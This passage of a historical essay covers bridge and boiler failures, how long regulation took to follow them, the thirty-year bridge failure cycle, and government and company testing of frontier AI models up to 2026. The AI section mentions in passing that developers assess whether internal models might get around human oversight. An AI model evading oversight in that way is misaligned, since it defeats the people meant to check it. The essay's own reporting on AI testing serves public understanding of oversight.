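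Kirkaldy could easily have tested a tie, its fastenings and the lug together before the bridge opened, but nobody asked him to. The Open University's *Myths persist* reports that Kirkaldy denied testing the materials beforehand, whereas Bouch testified that he had sent Kirkaldy the wrought-iron ties.

The bridge may have been even weaker than his results suggest, because Law could only send joints that had survived the fall, and the weakest had probably broken already. The court did not call Kirkaldy as a witness, so it never heard why the results for the lugs were so scattered. No drawings of the lugs' broken surfaces survive either, although he made such drawings in other cases. They would have been valuable in the argument that followed.

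### Wind or fatigue

Bouch argued that the bridge fell because the wind had thrown a carriage off the rails and into a girder, much as Robert Stephenson had blamed a derailment for the collapse at the Dee. The court found little evidence for Bouch's account. For more than a century afterwards, most writers accepted that the wind had blown the bridge down.

Martin and MacLeod used a computer model of one pier to work out how this could have happened. The columns on the windward side were poorly anchored, because Bouch's low wind allowance implied they would never lift. With a train on the bridge, they began to lift at a wind speed of about 53 miles an hour. This put more load on the ties, and the weakest joint Kirkaldy tested would have failed at about 66 miles an hour, and an average joint at 68. The train made the pier more likely to overturn, because the wind on the train's side did more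 to tip the pier than the train's weight did to hold it down.

In *Forensic engineering* (2002), Peter Lewis and Ken Reynolds argued instead that the lugs had failed from fatigue. They enlarged photographs taken for the inquiry and found lines on some of the broken lugs that looked like successive positions of a growing crack. On their account, passing trains made the piers sway, the swaying cracked the lugs, and each broken lug let the pier sway further. They thought the bridge would eventually have fallen even without the storm.

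People had felt the bridge move. A former provost (mayor) of Dundee, himself an engineer, timed trains through the 3,149 feet of high girders. A train at the speed limit should have taken 86 seconds, but two trains took 50, which is about 43 miles an hour. He noticed the girders moving sideways by an inch or two and complained three times. He eventually switched to the ferry for trips in the direction that trains ran fastest.

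Martin and MacLeod replied that the lugs had not gone through enough load cycles to fail by fatigue. They assumed that a pier swayed once every five seconds, so a passing train would rock it about twice, making 74,000 cycles over the life of the bridge. Modern cast iron of similar strength survives about a million cycles at up to 47% of its breaking stress, even when each cycle reverses the load. The Tay ties could only pull, which is less damaging than a reversing load. By a separate calculation, wind gusts would have used up only 7% of the lugs' fatigue life.

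Lewis and Colin Gagg objected in 2011 that Victorian iron was worse than modern iron, and that for thick castings the safe proportion could be as low as 34%. Tom Martin answered in *Fatigue Theory*, on his Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages. He now found that a pier swayed nearly once a second, which raised the number of cycles from trains to 370,000. His estimate of the damage from wind rose to 16%, or to 62% if the safe proportion was 33%.

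This answer is weaker than it looks, because its pessimistic case assumes a higher safe load than Martin used in 2004. He had then taken 47% of Kirkaldy's average of 22.2 tons, or 10.4 tons. In the new calculation he started from 40 tons, halfway between Kirkaldy's result and the theoretical 59, though no complete joint had held more than 25.1. His pessimistic case took a third of that 40, or about 13 tons. A third of Kirkaldy's average would be 7.4 tons, which would put the damage well above 62%.

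The evidence about the wind is better. Observers near Dundee recorded the wind 1,696 times during the bridge's life, and they took the only reading above force 9 on the Beaufort scale an hour and three-quarters after the collapse. Benjamin Baker, an engineer who gave evidence for Bouch, estimated the pressure at no more than 15 pounds per square foot because nearby windows and chimneys were undamaged. But the high girders were more exposed than those buildings, and different shapes catch the wind differently.

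Martin's later estimate of the wind, however, is hard to reconcile with the bridge's survival in earlier gales. He puts the gusts in a force 10 storm at 104 miles an hour. By the same ratio, a force 8 gale would gust to more than 60, close to the speed at which the bridge fails in his model. Yet the bridge survived all 52 gales of force 8 or 9 that the Dundee observers recorded. Few of those gales can have struck it side-on with a train in the high girders, and the bridge may have been stronger in 1878 than at the end of 1879. The court thought that earlier gales had strained it.

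The bridge most likely fell because an exceptional wind broke joints that were weak from the start and had since worked loose. Fatigue may have cracked some of the lugs, but it isn't needed to explain the collapse, because even intact lugs were weak enough to break.

### Fifty-six pounds per square foot

The Board followed the two engineers' advice and appointed a committee on wind pressure. Barlow and Yolland sat on it with the engineers John Hawkshaw and William Armstrong and the physicist George Stokes, who had helped the Royal Commission with its theory of moving loads. Weather stations mostly recorded how many miles of wind passed in an hour, which hides short gusts. The committee compared these records with pressures measured at an observatory near Liverpool and found that, in high winds, a simple formula fitted well:

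P = V² ÷ 100

Here V is the number of miles of wind in an hour and P is the highest pressure during the storm, in pounds per square foot. Glasgow recorded 71 miles in an hour on the night of the disaster, which gives a pressure of about 50 pounds.

In 1881 the committee recommended that engineers design railway bridges for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot, with a factor of safety of 4, or 2 where only the structure's weight kept it from toppling. The table converts the pressure figures into the sideways force on one high girder of the Tay Bridge with a train inside it.

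| Figure | Pounds per square foot | Sideways force |
|---|---|---|
| Bouch's allowance | 10 | 16.7 tons |
| Baker's estimate of the storm | 15 | 25.1 tons |
| Design figure given by Pole and Stewart | 20 | 33.5 tons |
| Overturns a pier with a train on it, by Law's calculation | 32.7 | 54.7 tons |
| American practice | 50 | 83.7 tons |
| The committee's rule | 56 | 93.8 tons |

The Open University's *5.4 Expert evidence* reports the figure that Law calculated by treating the pier as a rigid block with no bolts to hold it down. Under the new rule, such a pier would have had to withstand 2 × 56 = 112 pounds per square foot, more than three times Law's figure.

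The rule also applied to the new railway bridge over the Firth of Forth. Bouch had designed a suspension bridge with towers 600 feet high, but its promoters abandoned the design after the disaster. Baker and John Fowler designed a massive steel bridge instead, with towers that lean inwards from a wide base. According to the Open University, Parliament also told the Board of Trade to inspect the new bridge at every stage of construction. At the Tay, Hutchinson had seen only the finished bridge, after paint had covered the castings.

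Baker had told the court that in 15 years of looking he had never known the wind to overturn a structure able to withstand 20 pounds per square foot. He now had to design for nearly three times as much. His own measurements at the Forth later showed that meteorologists had been overestimating wind pressure, so the rule was probably stricter than necessary for very long spans. It required some extra steel, but it left Baker and Fowler free to build a bridge unlike any other in Britain, which answers much of Brunel's old objection to rules.

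Inspectors also became harder to satisfy. In 1880 they tested another of Bouch's viaducts, over the South Esk at Montrose, with standing and moving loads for 36 hours. The structure bent badly out of shape, and they declared eight of its piers unsafe. The railway had to rebuild it before the line could open. Barlow, a member of the court that had found the faults in the Tay Bridge, designed its replacement, which opened in 1887.

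### Hidden flaws in old girders

The new rule covered only wind, and the inspections covered only new lines, so neither dealt with the plain cast-iron girders already carrying trains over roads and streams. On 27 November 1882 one of these girders broke at Inverythan, in Aberdeenshire. The engine got across, but most of the train fell onto the road below, killing eight people.

The girder was 39 feet long and had been in constant use for 25 years. Investigators found a hollow 6 inches long where the upright web met the flange and the metal was thickest. The hollow lay under a skin of sound iron and reduced the working area of the bottom flange from 36 square inches to 28. Samples of the iron broke at 7.5 tons per square inch on average, but at only about 4.5 near the hollow.

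On paper the girder was strong enough. The Board required a cast-iron girder to hold six times the weight of the train plus three times the weight of the bridge. Each girder carried 10.5 tons of train and 10.5 tons of bridge. If the weight of the bridge counts as half because it is spread along the girder, the requirement was

6 × 10.5 + 3 × 5.25 = 78.75 tons

at the centre. The inspector calculated that a sound girder would break at 80 tons, and he described it as only just above the requirement, which fits this reading of the rule.

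The girder probably broke because repeated loading had made a crack grow outwards from the hollow until too little sound iron was left. Part of the broken surface was already rusty, so a crack must have been open for some time before the accident. The hollow alone does not seem to explain the break. With 28 square inches of flange instead of 36, the girder should still have held about 80 × 28 ÷ 36 = 62 tons, roughly four times its load, and more than twice its load even if all the iron had been as weak as the worst sample.

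The inspector blamed nobody, but he was worried because no routine inspection could have found the hollow. He wrote that if a girder with no outward sign of weakness could break after 25 years, "it is very difficult to know what steps should be taken". A proof load would not have helped, since the girder had carried trains every day. Tests of the iron would have helped only if someone had happened to cut a sample from the bad spot, and cutting it would have ruined the girder.

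The practical solution was to stop using cast iron in this way. The railway quickly replaced its eight similar bridges, and every railway company in Britain received a warning. Most did little until 1 May 1891, when a cast-iron girder broke under a passenger train at Norwood Junction in south London. Only one passenger was hurt, but the line was busy and the accident could easily have been much worse. Railway companies then began to replace their cast-iron underbridges in large numbers, 44 years after the jury at the Dee had called the metal treacherous.

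### Making tests comparable

By the time of the Tay inquiry, a buyer could have iron or steel tested in many places, but results from different laboratories were often not comparable. Strength was the easiest result to compare. Unwin wrote that if the load rises steadily over a short time, the breaking stress is nearly independent of the size and shape of the bar. Engineers relied on the amount of stretch to judge whether a metal was brittle, but that figure depends heavily on how the tester measures it.

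The problem is the gauge length, the distance between the two marks that the tester scratches on the bar before pulling it. A ductile bar first stretches evenly along its whole length, then narrows at one place and stretches much more there. Suppose a steel bar 1 inch thick stretches evenly by 20% and then by an extra half inch around the break.

| Gauge length | Total stretch between the marks | Elongation |
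|---|---|---|
| 2 inches | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 inches | 45% |
| 8 inches | 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1 inches | 26% |
| 10 inches | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 inches | 25% |

The steel is the same each time, yet a contract that required 30% elongation without stating a gauge length would accept it in the first case and reject it in the other two. A maker could make ordinary steel look excellent by choosing the short length. Kirkaldy's table for the India Office avoided this problem by specifying how much the bar narrowed at the break, which does not depend on where the marks are.

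Thickness also affects the measured elongation. A bar of the same steel 2 inches thick narrows over a longer stretch and gains about an extra inch there. Over 8 inches its elongation is (1.6 + 1) ÷ 8 = 33%, so it seems more ductile than the thinner bar. Over 16 inches it is (3.2 + 1) ÷ 16 = 26%, the same as for the thinner bar over 8 inches. Testers can therefore compare bars of different sizes if they keep the gauge length in a fixed proportion to the thickness.

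Tests also had to use the same shape of bar and the same loading speed. A ductile bar with a short groove cut round it breaks at a higher stress than a long bar of uniform thickness, because the thicker metal on either side of the groove stops the bar from narrowing there. Martin and MacLeod cite modern tests in which cast iron broke at a load 10 to 15% lower when testers applied the load quickly.

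State laboratories were well placed to settle such details because they were free to publish their methods. Johann Bauschinger, who ran the one in Munich, confirmed Wöhler's results on repeated loading, and his measurements of how metals stretch were among the most exact of the time. Switzerland opened a testing station in Zurich in 1880 under Ludwig von Tetmajer. When a railway bridge at Münchenstein, near Basel, collapsed under a train in June 1891 and killed more than 70 people, the Swiss government could ask an existing laboratory to investigate.

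In 1884 Bauschinger invited the heads of other laboratories, along with engineers and manufacturers, to Munich to agree on common methods. Further conferences followed in Dresden, Berlin and Vienna. The participants drew up rules for the shape and gauge length of test bars and for the design and checking of testing machines. Bauschinger died in 1893, and two years later a meeting in Zurich turned the conferences into a permanent body, the International Association for Testing Materials, with Tetmajer as president.

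American members formed their own section in Philadelphia in 1898, which became the independent American Society for Testing Materials in 1902. Its leading figure, Charles Dudley, was a chemist with the Pennsylvania Railroad. He had spent years arguing with steelmakers over rail quality and wanted makers and buyers to write specifications together. The society's immediate purpose was to end disputes between companies that bought steel and those that sold it, though safety played some part, since broken rails were dangerous as well as expensive.

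The British effort began with a complaint about waste. In 1895 an iron merchant, H. J. Skelton, protested that engineers and architects ordered beams in so many different shapes that mills could not produce them economically. The main engineering institutions set up the Engineering Standards Committee in 1901, and it soon cut the number of standard steel sections from 175 to 113. Testing came next. Unwin reported to the committee in 1903 on the effect of gauge length and gave a formula for it:

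elongation = b + c × √A ÷ L

Here b is the even stretch, c is a constant for the metal, A is the cross-sectional area of the bar and L is the gauge length. In 1904 the committee published standard shapes for tensile test bars. Britain also had a state laboratory by then, the National Physical Laboratory, founded in 1900.

These standards made it much easier to buy good steel, but they would not have prevented the Tay Bridge collapse, because the bridge's iron was satisfactory and its joints failed. A standard test bar has a smooth, even shape so that only the metal affects the result. The test therefore does not measure the effect of the badly shaped holes and loose bolts that weaken a real structure.

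Countries also had not fully agreed on standards. German laboratories commonly set the gauge length at ten times the thickness of a round bar, while British and American testers often used 8 inches for plates whatever their thickness. The International Association held its last congress in New York in 1912, and the outbreak of war in 1914 ended its work.

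## How long it took to get from failure to rule

Governments usually began investigating a structural failure quickly, but some took decades to act on the findings. The table gives the delays for the Dee, Ashtabula and Tay collapses and for four other cases: steamboat boilers in the United States, a railway collision at Armagh in Ireland, a railway bridge at Münchenstein in Switzerland, and a factory boiler in Brockton, Massachusetts. A dash marks a stage without a firm date.

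| Case | Failure | Failure to inquiry | Inquiry to findings | Findings to common practice | Failure to binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1830 | about a year | 5 years | at least 13 years | 8 years to a weak law, 22 to a required test |
| Dee | 24 May 1847 | 95 days | about 23 months | about 42 years for plain cast-iron girders | nearly 12 years, for wrought iron only |
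| Ashtabula | 29 December 1876 | 3 days | about a month | — | none by 1887 |
| Tay | 28 December 1879 | 3 days | 6 months | about a year for new railway bridges | 1 to 2 years |
| Armagh | 12 June 1889 | 1 day | 25 days | — | 79 days |
| Münchenstein | 14 June 1891 | — | — | still under way in 1895 | 14 months |
| Brockton | 10 March 1905 | — | — | — | 10 years to a published code, binding only where a state adopted it |

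In the four bridge and train cases with full dates, the authorities appointed investigators within about three months and had their findings within about two years. Only the boiler experiments took longer. The last two columns vary far more, from 79 days to more than forty years.

Some entries depend on the choice of events. The time from collapse to findings at the Dee would be only about three weeks if we counted the findings of the government's first two investigators instead of the Royal Commission's. Nothing links the five-ton limit of 1859 to the collapse, and the Dee row includes it only because it was the next binding rule on the strength of iron bridges.

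### Steamboat boilers

In 1824 a boiler on the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines, but the proposal died because members knew almost nothing about boilers and the session was nearly over, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In 1830 the Helen McGregor blew up near Memphis, killing about 60. This time the House told the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he paid the Franklin Institute, a new society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, to run experiments. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*).

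Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team tested boilers and blew some up in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that an overheated boiler split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also found that the more water they injected into a boiler full of very hot steam, the further the pressure fell. This contradicted another theory, that the water flashed into vapour and burst the boiler. The tests also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, so a weak one was dangerous even in ordinary use.

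Most explosions happened at or near a dock. Crews kept the fires burning during a stop to save time, but the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped with the boat. The water level in the boiler dropped, and the fire overheated and weakened the exposed metal. Rivermen knew that low water was dangerous but not why, and few saw the Institute's report, of which only 500 separate copies were printed. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from it.

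In 1832 a House committee proposed federally funded inspections and a ban on raising steam at a stop without enough water. Petitions had been arriving for years, but Congress passed no law until 1838, after the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati that April and killed 151 people. The law required two inspections a year but did not define "safe." The boat's owner paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, which was the inspector's only pay for the work. Langlois and colleagues consider even a careful visual inspection essentially useless without a pressure test.

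The act of 1852 required such a test every year, at one and a half times the working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. A typical boiler was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch wrought-iron plate. The stress around a boiler is

S = p × D ÷ (2 × t)

where p is the pressure, D the diameter and t the thickness of the plate. At the highest permitted pressure this gives 110 × 42 ÷ (2 × 0.25) = 9,240 pounds per square inch, or 4.1 tons. The test raised it to 6.2 tons. Good plate broke at about 20 tons, so it had to lose more than two-thirds of its strength before it would fail the test, although a riveted joint would fail sooner. The test also could not show whether a crew would let the water run low. The act therefore required an adequate water supply as well as licensed engineers.

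Langlois and colleagues estimated the number of explosions on the western rivers for each mile that a passenger or crew member travelled. These are simple averages of their yearly rates:

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 4.4 |
| 1833–1837 | 2.3 |
| 1839–1843 | 1.0 |
| 1848–1852 | 0.8 |
| 1853–1857 | 0.2 |

Steamboat travel was becoming safer long before Congress acted. Measured against that trend, the law of 1838 had no measurable effect, while the law of 1852 had a large one. From 1853 to 1860, the explosion rate averaged a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted. The rate predicted for 1860 was still higher than the actual rate for 1853, so the 1852 law may have brought the improvement forward by at least seven years.

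That estimate comes from a first draft and uses only eight years of data after the law. Pumps that kept working while a boat was stopped also came into wide use just before 1852, and they may explain part of the effect.

### Brockton and the engineers' code

The law of 1852 covered passenger steamboats. Cargo boats stayed under the older system for many years, and neither law covered factory boilers. On 10 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, killing 58 people, injuring 117 and levelling the building. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, calls it one of the most important accidents that proved the need for boiler laws. Nearly all of the thousands of explosions in the United States and Europe during the nineteenth century had attracted only local attention.

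The society conceived its boiler code in 1911, six years after the Brockton explosion. It published the first edition, dated 1914, in 1915, ten years after the explosion. The code's 114 small pages contained rules for designing, making and inspecting boilers. Volunteers wrote it, and it had legal force only in states that adopted it. Today 49 of the 50 states have made parts of it law.

### Armagh

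On the morning of 12 June 1889, an excursion train of 15 vehicles left Armagh, carrying Sunday-school children and other passengers. Its engine stalled just short of the top of a long slope. The railway clerk in charge decided to take the train on in two parts, so his men put stones behind some of the wheels and uncoupled the last ten vehicles. The driver then eased back slightly, and the ten vehicles began to roll. They ran downhill for a mile and a half and hit the next train, which had left Armagh about 20 minutes after the first. The collision killed 78 people and injured 260.

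The Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* was written by Major-General Hutchinson, who had inspected the Tay Bridge eleven years earlier. He had an experienced driver take the same engine up the slope with a similar load, and it reached the top without difficulty at about 15 miles an hour. He blamed the stall on poor handling of the engine and the runaway mainly on the clerk's decisions.

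Hutchinson also thought that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the collision. The train had a vacuum brake that worked only while the pipe along the train was whole, so uncoupling the vehicles released it. In an automatic vacuum brake, the vacuum holds the brakes off, so they come on if the pipe parts. The block system, which keeps a train out of a section of line until the one ahead has left it, would have held the second train at Armagh and made the collision much less severe. The Board already required it on new lines, but this one opened in 1864, before the requirement.

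Hutchinson reported on 8 July. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the minister in charge of the Board, already had a bill before Parliament. On 23 July he told the Commons that its clauses on wagon couplings faced "very large and persistent opposition", according to Hansard. He withdrew it and introduced a shorter one a week later. The Irish Statute Book dates the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* to 30 August.

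The law came 79 days after the collision, but the Board had recommended automatic brakes for years. Six days after the collision, an MP reminded Hicks Beach of the Board's circular of 30 August 1877 (Hansard). The law came exactly twelve years after that circular. In July, another MP asked whether the company used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles of line (Hansard).

The Act also took time to change the trains. Its text, reproduced in Festipedia's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1889*, let the Board order a company to adopt the block system and better brakes by a set date. McNally's *A runaway disaster* quotes a railway history which says that the companies complied "with an ill grace and some shuffling", but that serious accidents from inadequate brakes then ceased.

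### Münchenstein

Two years later, on 14 June 1891, a railway bridge over the river Birs at Münchenstein collapsed under a train of about 300 tonnes. ITJ's *Switzerland's worst railway accident* (2021) puts the toll at 73 dead and 171 injured. Gustave Eiffel had designed the bridge in 1875, and a flood had damaged it ten years before it fell.

The bridge was very light. It weighed 1.2 tonnes per metre over a span of 42 metres, according to the *Rapport sur les épreuves de charge jusqu'à rupture de l'ancien pont* (1895) by the Département fédéral suisse des postes et des chemins de fer. A Swiss bridge of 1856 spanning only 25 metres weighed 1.73 tonnes per metre, although a longer bridge normally needs more metal per metre. The department admitted in the report that Swiss engineers of the previous thirty years had often aimed for lightness and had sometimes chosen new designs with faulty details.

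The federal government issued binding rules on 19 August 1892, 14 months after the collapse. The ordinance's title, *Verordnung betreffend Berechnung und Prüfung der eisernen Brücken- und Dachconstructionen*, indicates that it covered the calculation and testing of iron bridges and roofs. Brühwiler (2011), in *The new Swiss Codes for engineering of existing structures*, explains that the rules imposed the same safety requirements on all the private railways, for both old and new bridges. An old bridge could exceed the permitted stress by up to 30%. Without this allowance, the railways would probably have had to rebuild many usable bridges at once.

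By 1895 the checks had led railways to strengthen several bridges and replace a few, which gave engineers a rare chance to break a complete bridge. A bridge at Wolhusen, built in 1874 with a span of about 48 metres, came out of service in July 1893. Engineers set it up on the river bank and loaded it until it collapsed. They found no hidden damage, and a compressed bar buckled in line with the usual calculations. The Swiss had therefore made their rule before testing one of its main assumptions, whereas in Britain after the Dee collapse the experiments came first and no general rule followed for a decade.

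### What made the difference

In the three fastest cases, the authorities could use a known remedy. Automatic brakes were in use on other railways, French and American engineers already allowed for strong winds, and the Swiss could extend existing methods of calculation to every bridge. But nobody in 1830 or 1847 understood the failures well enough to write a good rule.

Ohio had no equivalent of the Board of Trade or the Swiss federal railway inspectors, so knowing the remedy was not enough after the Ashtabula collapse. The legislature would have had to create an inspector's post as well as pass a rule.

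A single terrible accident also helped, but the Ashtabula bridge collapse killed at least as many people as Armagh. The first Armagh bill offers a closer comparison. It included coupling clauses to protect workers who went between wagons to join them, where they could be crushed by the buffers. According to Hansard, one MP spoke of "a sad number of men killed every year". These men died one at a time, and the coupling clauses did not become law. The clauses on passenger brakes did, after the Armagh accident killed 78 people.

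Opposition could also have produced that result, because the owners of private wagons had fought the coupling clauses. But owners did not always resist regulation, and much depended on who had to pay. In 1852 western steamboat owners wanted a new inspection system, partly because the government would pay for it. They also persuaded Congress to drop an 1838 provision that treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence.

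Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of four influences that often occurred together. A ready remedy and an authority that could impose it probably mattered most, because the fastest cases had both. Even then, a disaster often only completed a process that had begun years earlier. The steamboat act of 1852 came 28 years after the Aetna explosion.

### The failures missing from the table

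These lags also come from an unrepresentative sample. A lag from failure to rule can be measured only if somebody made a rule, and historians mainly record failures that killed many people or led to a change. Vose estimated that about 400 American bridges fell in ten years, and the table includes one of them.

Leaving out the failures that led to no rule makes governments look faster than they were. Suppose ten bridges fall. Three of the collapses lead to rules, after one, two and three years, and the other seven have led to none after twenty years. The average known lag is two years, but only two of the ten collapses led to a rule within that time.

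Modern records have a similar problem. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* discusses an American database in which New York appears to have had unusually many failures, probably because the state ran the database and reported to it more diligently than other states did.

### A collapse every thirty years

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker noticed a different interval, between one major bridge failure and the next. They had examined 143 accidents, according to Brady, in *The 30-year failure cycle*, and picked out these:

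| Bridge | Type | Year | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | trussed cast-iron girder | 1847 | — |
| Tay, Scotland | truss | 1879 | 32 |
| Quebec, Canada | cantilever | 1907 | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | suspension | 1940 | 33 |
| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | steel box girder | 1970 | 30 |

Sibly and Walker argued that engineers kept enlarging a successful type of bridge until something that had hardly mattered in small bridges became dangerous in large ones. The suspension bridge is the best example. In the 1850s John Roebling knew that wind could destroy a flexible deck, and he stiffened his bridges against it. This worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left out the stiffening. The deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 on the George Washington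 Bridge, and a wind of 42 miles an hour brought it down. Sibly and Walker suggested that thirty years might be long enough for engineers to lose touch with what the previous generation knew.

The four gaps each last 28 to 33 years. If the three middle dates had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance of all four gaps falling in that range would have been only about 1 in 4,000. But the dates are not a random sample, and someone who chooses five events from 143 accidents can fairly easily end up with an even series without meaning to. Bridge Forum's *Bridge Failure Database* lists collapses in nine of the ten years from 1950 to 1959, and none of those collapses is in the series. Sibly and Walker offered the timing as a point for discussion and accepted that it might be a coincidence.

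The generational explanation also fits some of the cases badly. Stephenson had helped introduce the trussed girder only about eight years before the Dee collapse, and he extended it to longer spans himself, so no knowledge had to pass between generations. Firth points out in *Learning from history* that box girders were still fairly new in 1970. Suspension bridges, by contrast, had existed for more than a century by 1940. Petroski, who has done most to publicise the pattern, acknowledges in *American Scientist* (2004) that none of the Tay's spans was longer than engineers had already managed elsewhere. The Dee, Quebec and Tacoma Narrows bridges are good evidence for the idea that success encourages engineers to overreach, but that idea does not require failures to come thirty years apart.

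In 1993 Petroski tried to use the pattern to predict the next failure. He named cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from straight cables fixed to towers, as the type most likely to fail around 2000. They had vibration problems, but there was no major collapse. He then proposed two footbridges as the failure instead, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London. They swayed so much when they opened in 1999 and 2000 that the authorities closed them. Before the Paris bridge opened, 150 people had danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal such movement. The designers of both bridges had overlooked the small sideways push of each step. Once a bridge began to sway, people fell into step with it to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse.

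These footbridges show how a neglected force can become important, but neither fell. In an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006), Petroski wrote that the Millennium Bridge's closure "could be interpreted as a major bridge failure". On that reading, the next major failure is due around 2030. But he later excluded the fatal collapse of a road bridge in Minneapolis in 2007, because undersized connecting plates caused it rather than a new kind of behaviour. If a closed footbridge can count as a major failure and a fatal collapse can be left out, it is hard to see what would prove the 2030 forecast wrong.

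## Testing of frontier AI models, 2023 to December 2026

Governments began arranging tests of frontier AI models before any AI disaster comparable to the Dee or Tay collapse had occurred. In 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from leading developers to test the safety and security of their models, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). That October, President Biden signed an order requiring AI companies to share their safety test results with the government, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

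President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It had lasted less than 15 months, according to the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By contrast, the Board of Trade's five-ton limit was still the usual maximum for ordinary iron bridges 29 years after the circular of 1859. How quickly a rule follows a failure matters little if the rule is then withdrawn.

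Government testing bodies lasted longer. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The United States soon opened a similar body inside NIST, its standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to give NIST their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for telling the public about the tests. In May 2026 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). Together, these voluntary agreements allowed government staff to examine models from five of the main developers.

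### Company frameworks

Companies kept most of the testing, and the decision to release, in their own hands. OpenAI (2025), in an update on promises it had made at international summits, dates its first Preparedness Framework to December 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have published similar documents, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body. Testers look for the abilities that each framework lists as dangerous, such as help with biological weapons, often in this order:

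1. They compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, they can usually stop there.
2. If it does not, they test for a "bottleneck", a skill that experts think most would-be attackers lack. For a biological weapon, this might be practical laboratory work.
3. If no bottleneck remains, they run an uplift study in which novices attempt a harmless version of the main steps of an attack.

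The first step takes little work, but small increases can add up. Suppose testers accept a new model as similar to the last one if it scores up to 5% higher. After five releases, the score could have risen by 28% (1.05⁵ = 1.28) without anyone running a harder test. Stephenson's trussed girders grew from about 60 feet to 98 in much the same way. Testers could avoid this by comparing every model with the first one that passed. The Forum also suggests that they consider deeper tests when scores approach a threshold.

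The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out what happens after a bad test result. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches the "High" level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also add safeguards while it is still developing the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's top leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A bad result can therefore stop a release if the company's leaders follow their own rule. Amasa Stone was also free to reject advice about the Ashtabula bridge, and he fired the man who told him that its braces were too weak.

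### Europe, California and New York

The European Union turned part of this practice into law. Its AI Act entered into force in 2024 and, as CGTN notes, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents. CIO Dive reports that a code of practice under the Act also requires technical documentation for EU officials to review. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able under the Act to run its own evaluations of a model and to make the developer restrict or withdraw it. These powers mainly concern models already on the market, so they are more like a power to close a bridge than a power to delay its opening.

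In the United States, the states acted first. After vetoing Senate Bill 1047, California's governor signed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in September 2025. It requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, but does not let the state block a model because of a bad test result. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the European and Californian rules. OpenAI assesses models that it has released. In some cases it also assesses the risk that models used only by its staff might get around human oversight. Models still in training or testing receive the least attention, although the serious incidents of 2026 happened at those stages.

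### The federal framework of August 2026

The Trump administration hesitantly returned to testing in the spring of 2026. It cancelled a planned May signing of an order because Trump worried about American companies' lead in the global race (Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026)). An earlier draft had given the government 90 days to review a model, but the final version allowed 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Some people involved wanted to make the tests mandatory. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, secured the shorter window and a voluntary scheme, a source told Axios for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

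Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

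The agencies apparently met the deadline. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified. The rest is unclassified, but the White House has not published it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

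After staff from several companies attended a briefing on 4 August, sources told Axios that the framework covers only closed models, which outsiders cannot download, and only if they are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk (*Scoop*, 2026). It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and officials from several agencies take part. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan 2026) adds that companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Late that month, the NSA's deputy director declined to say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

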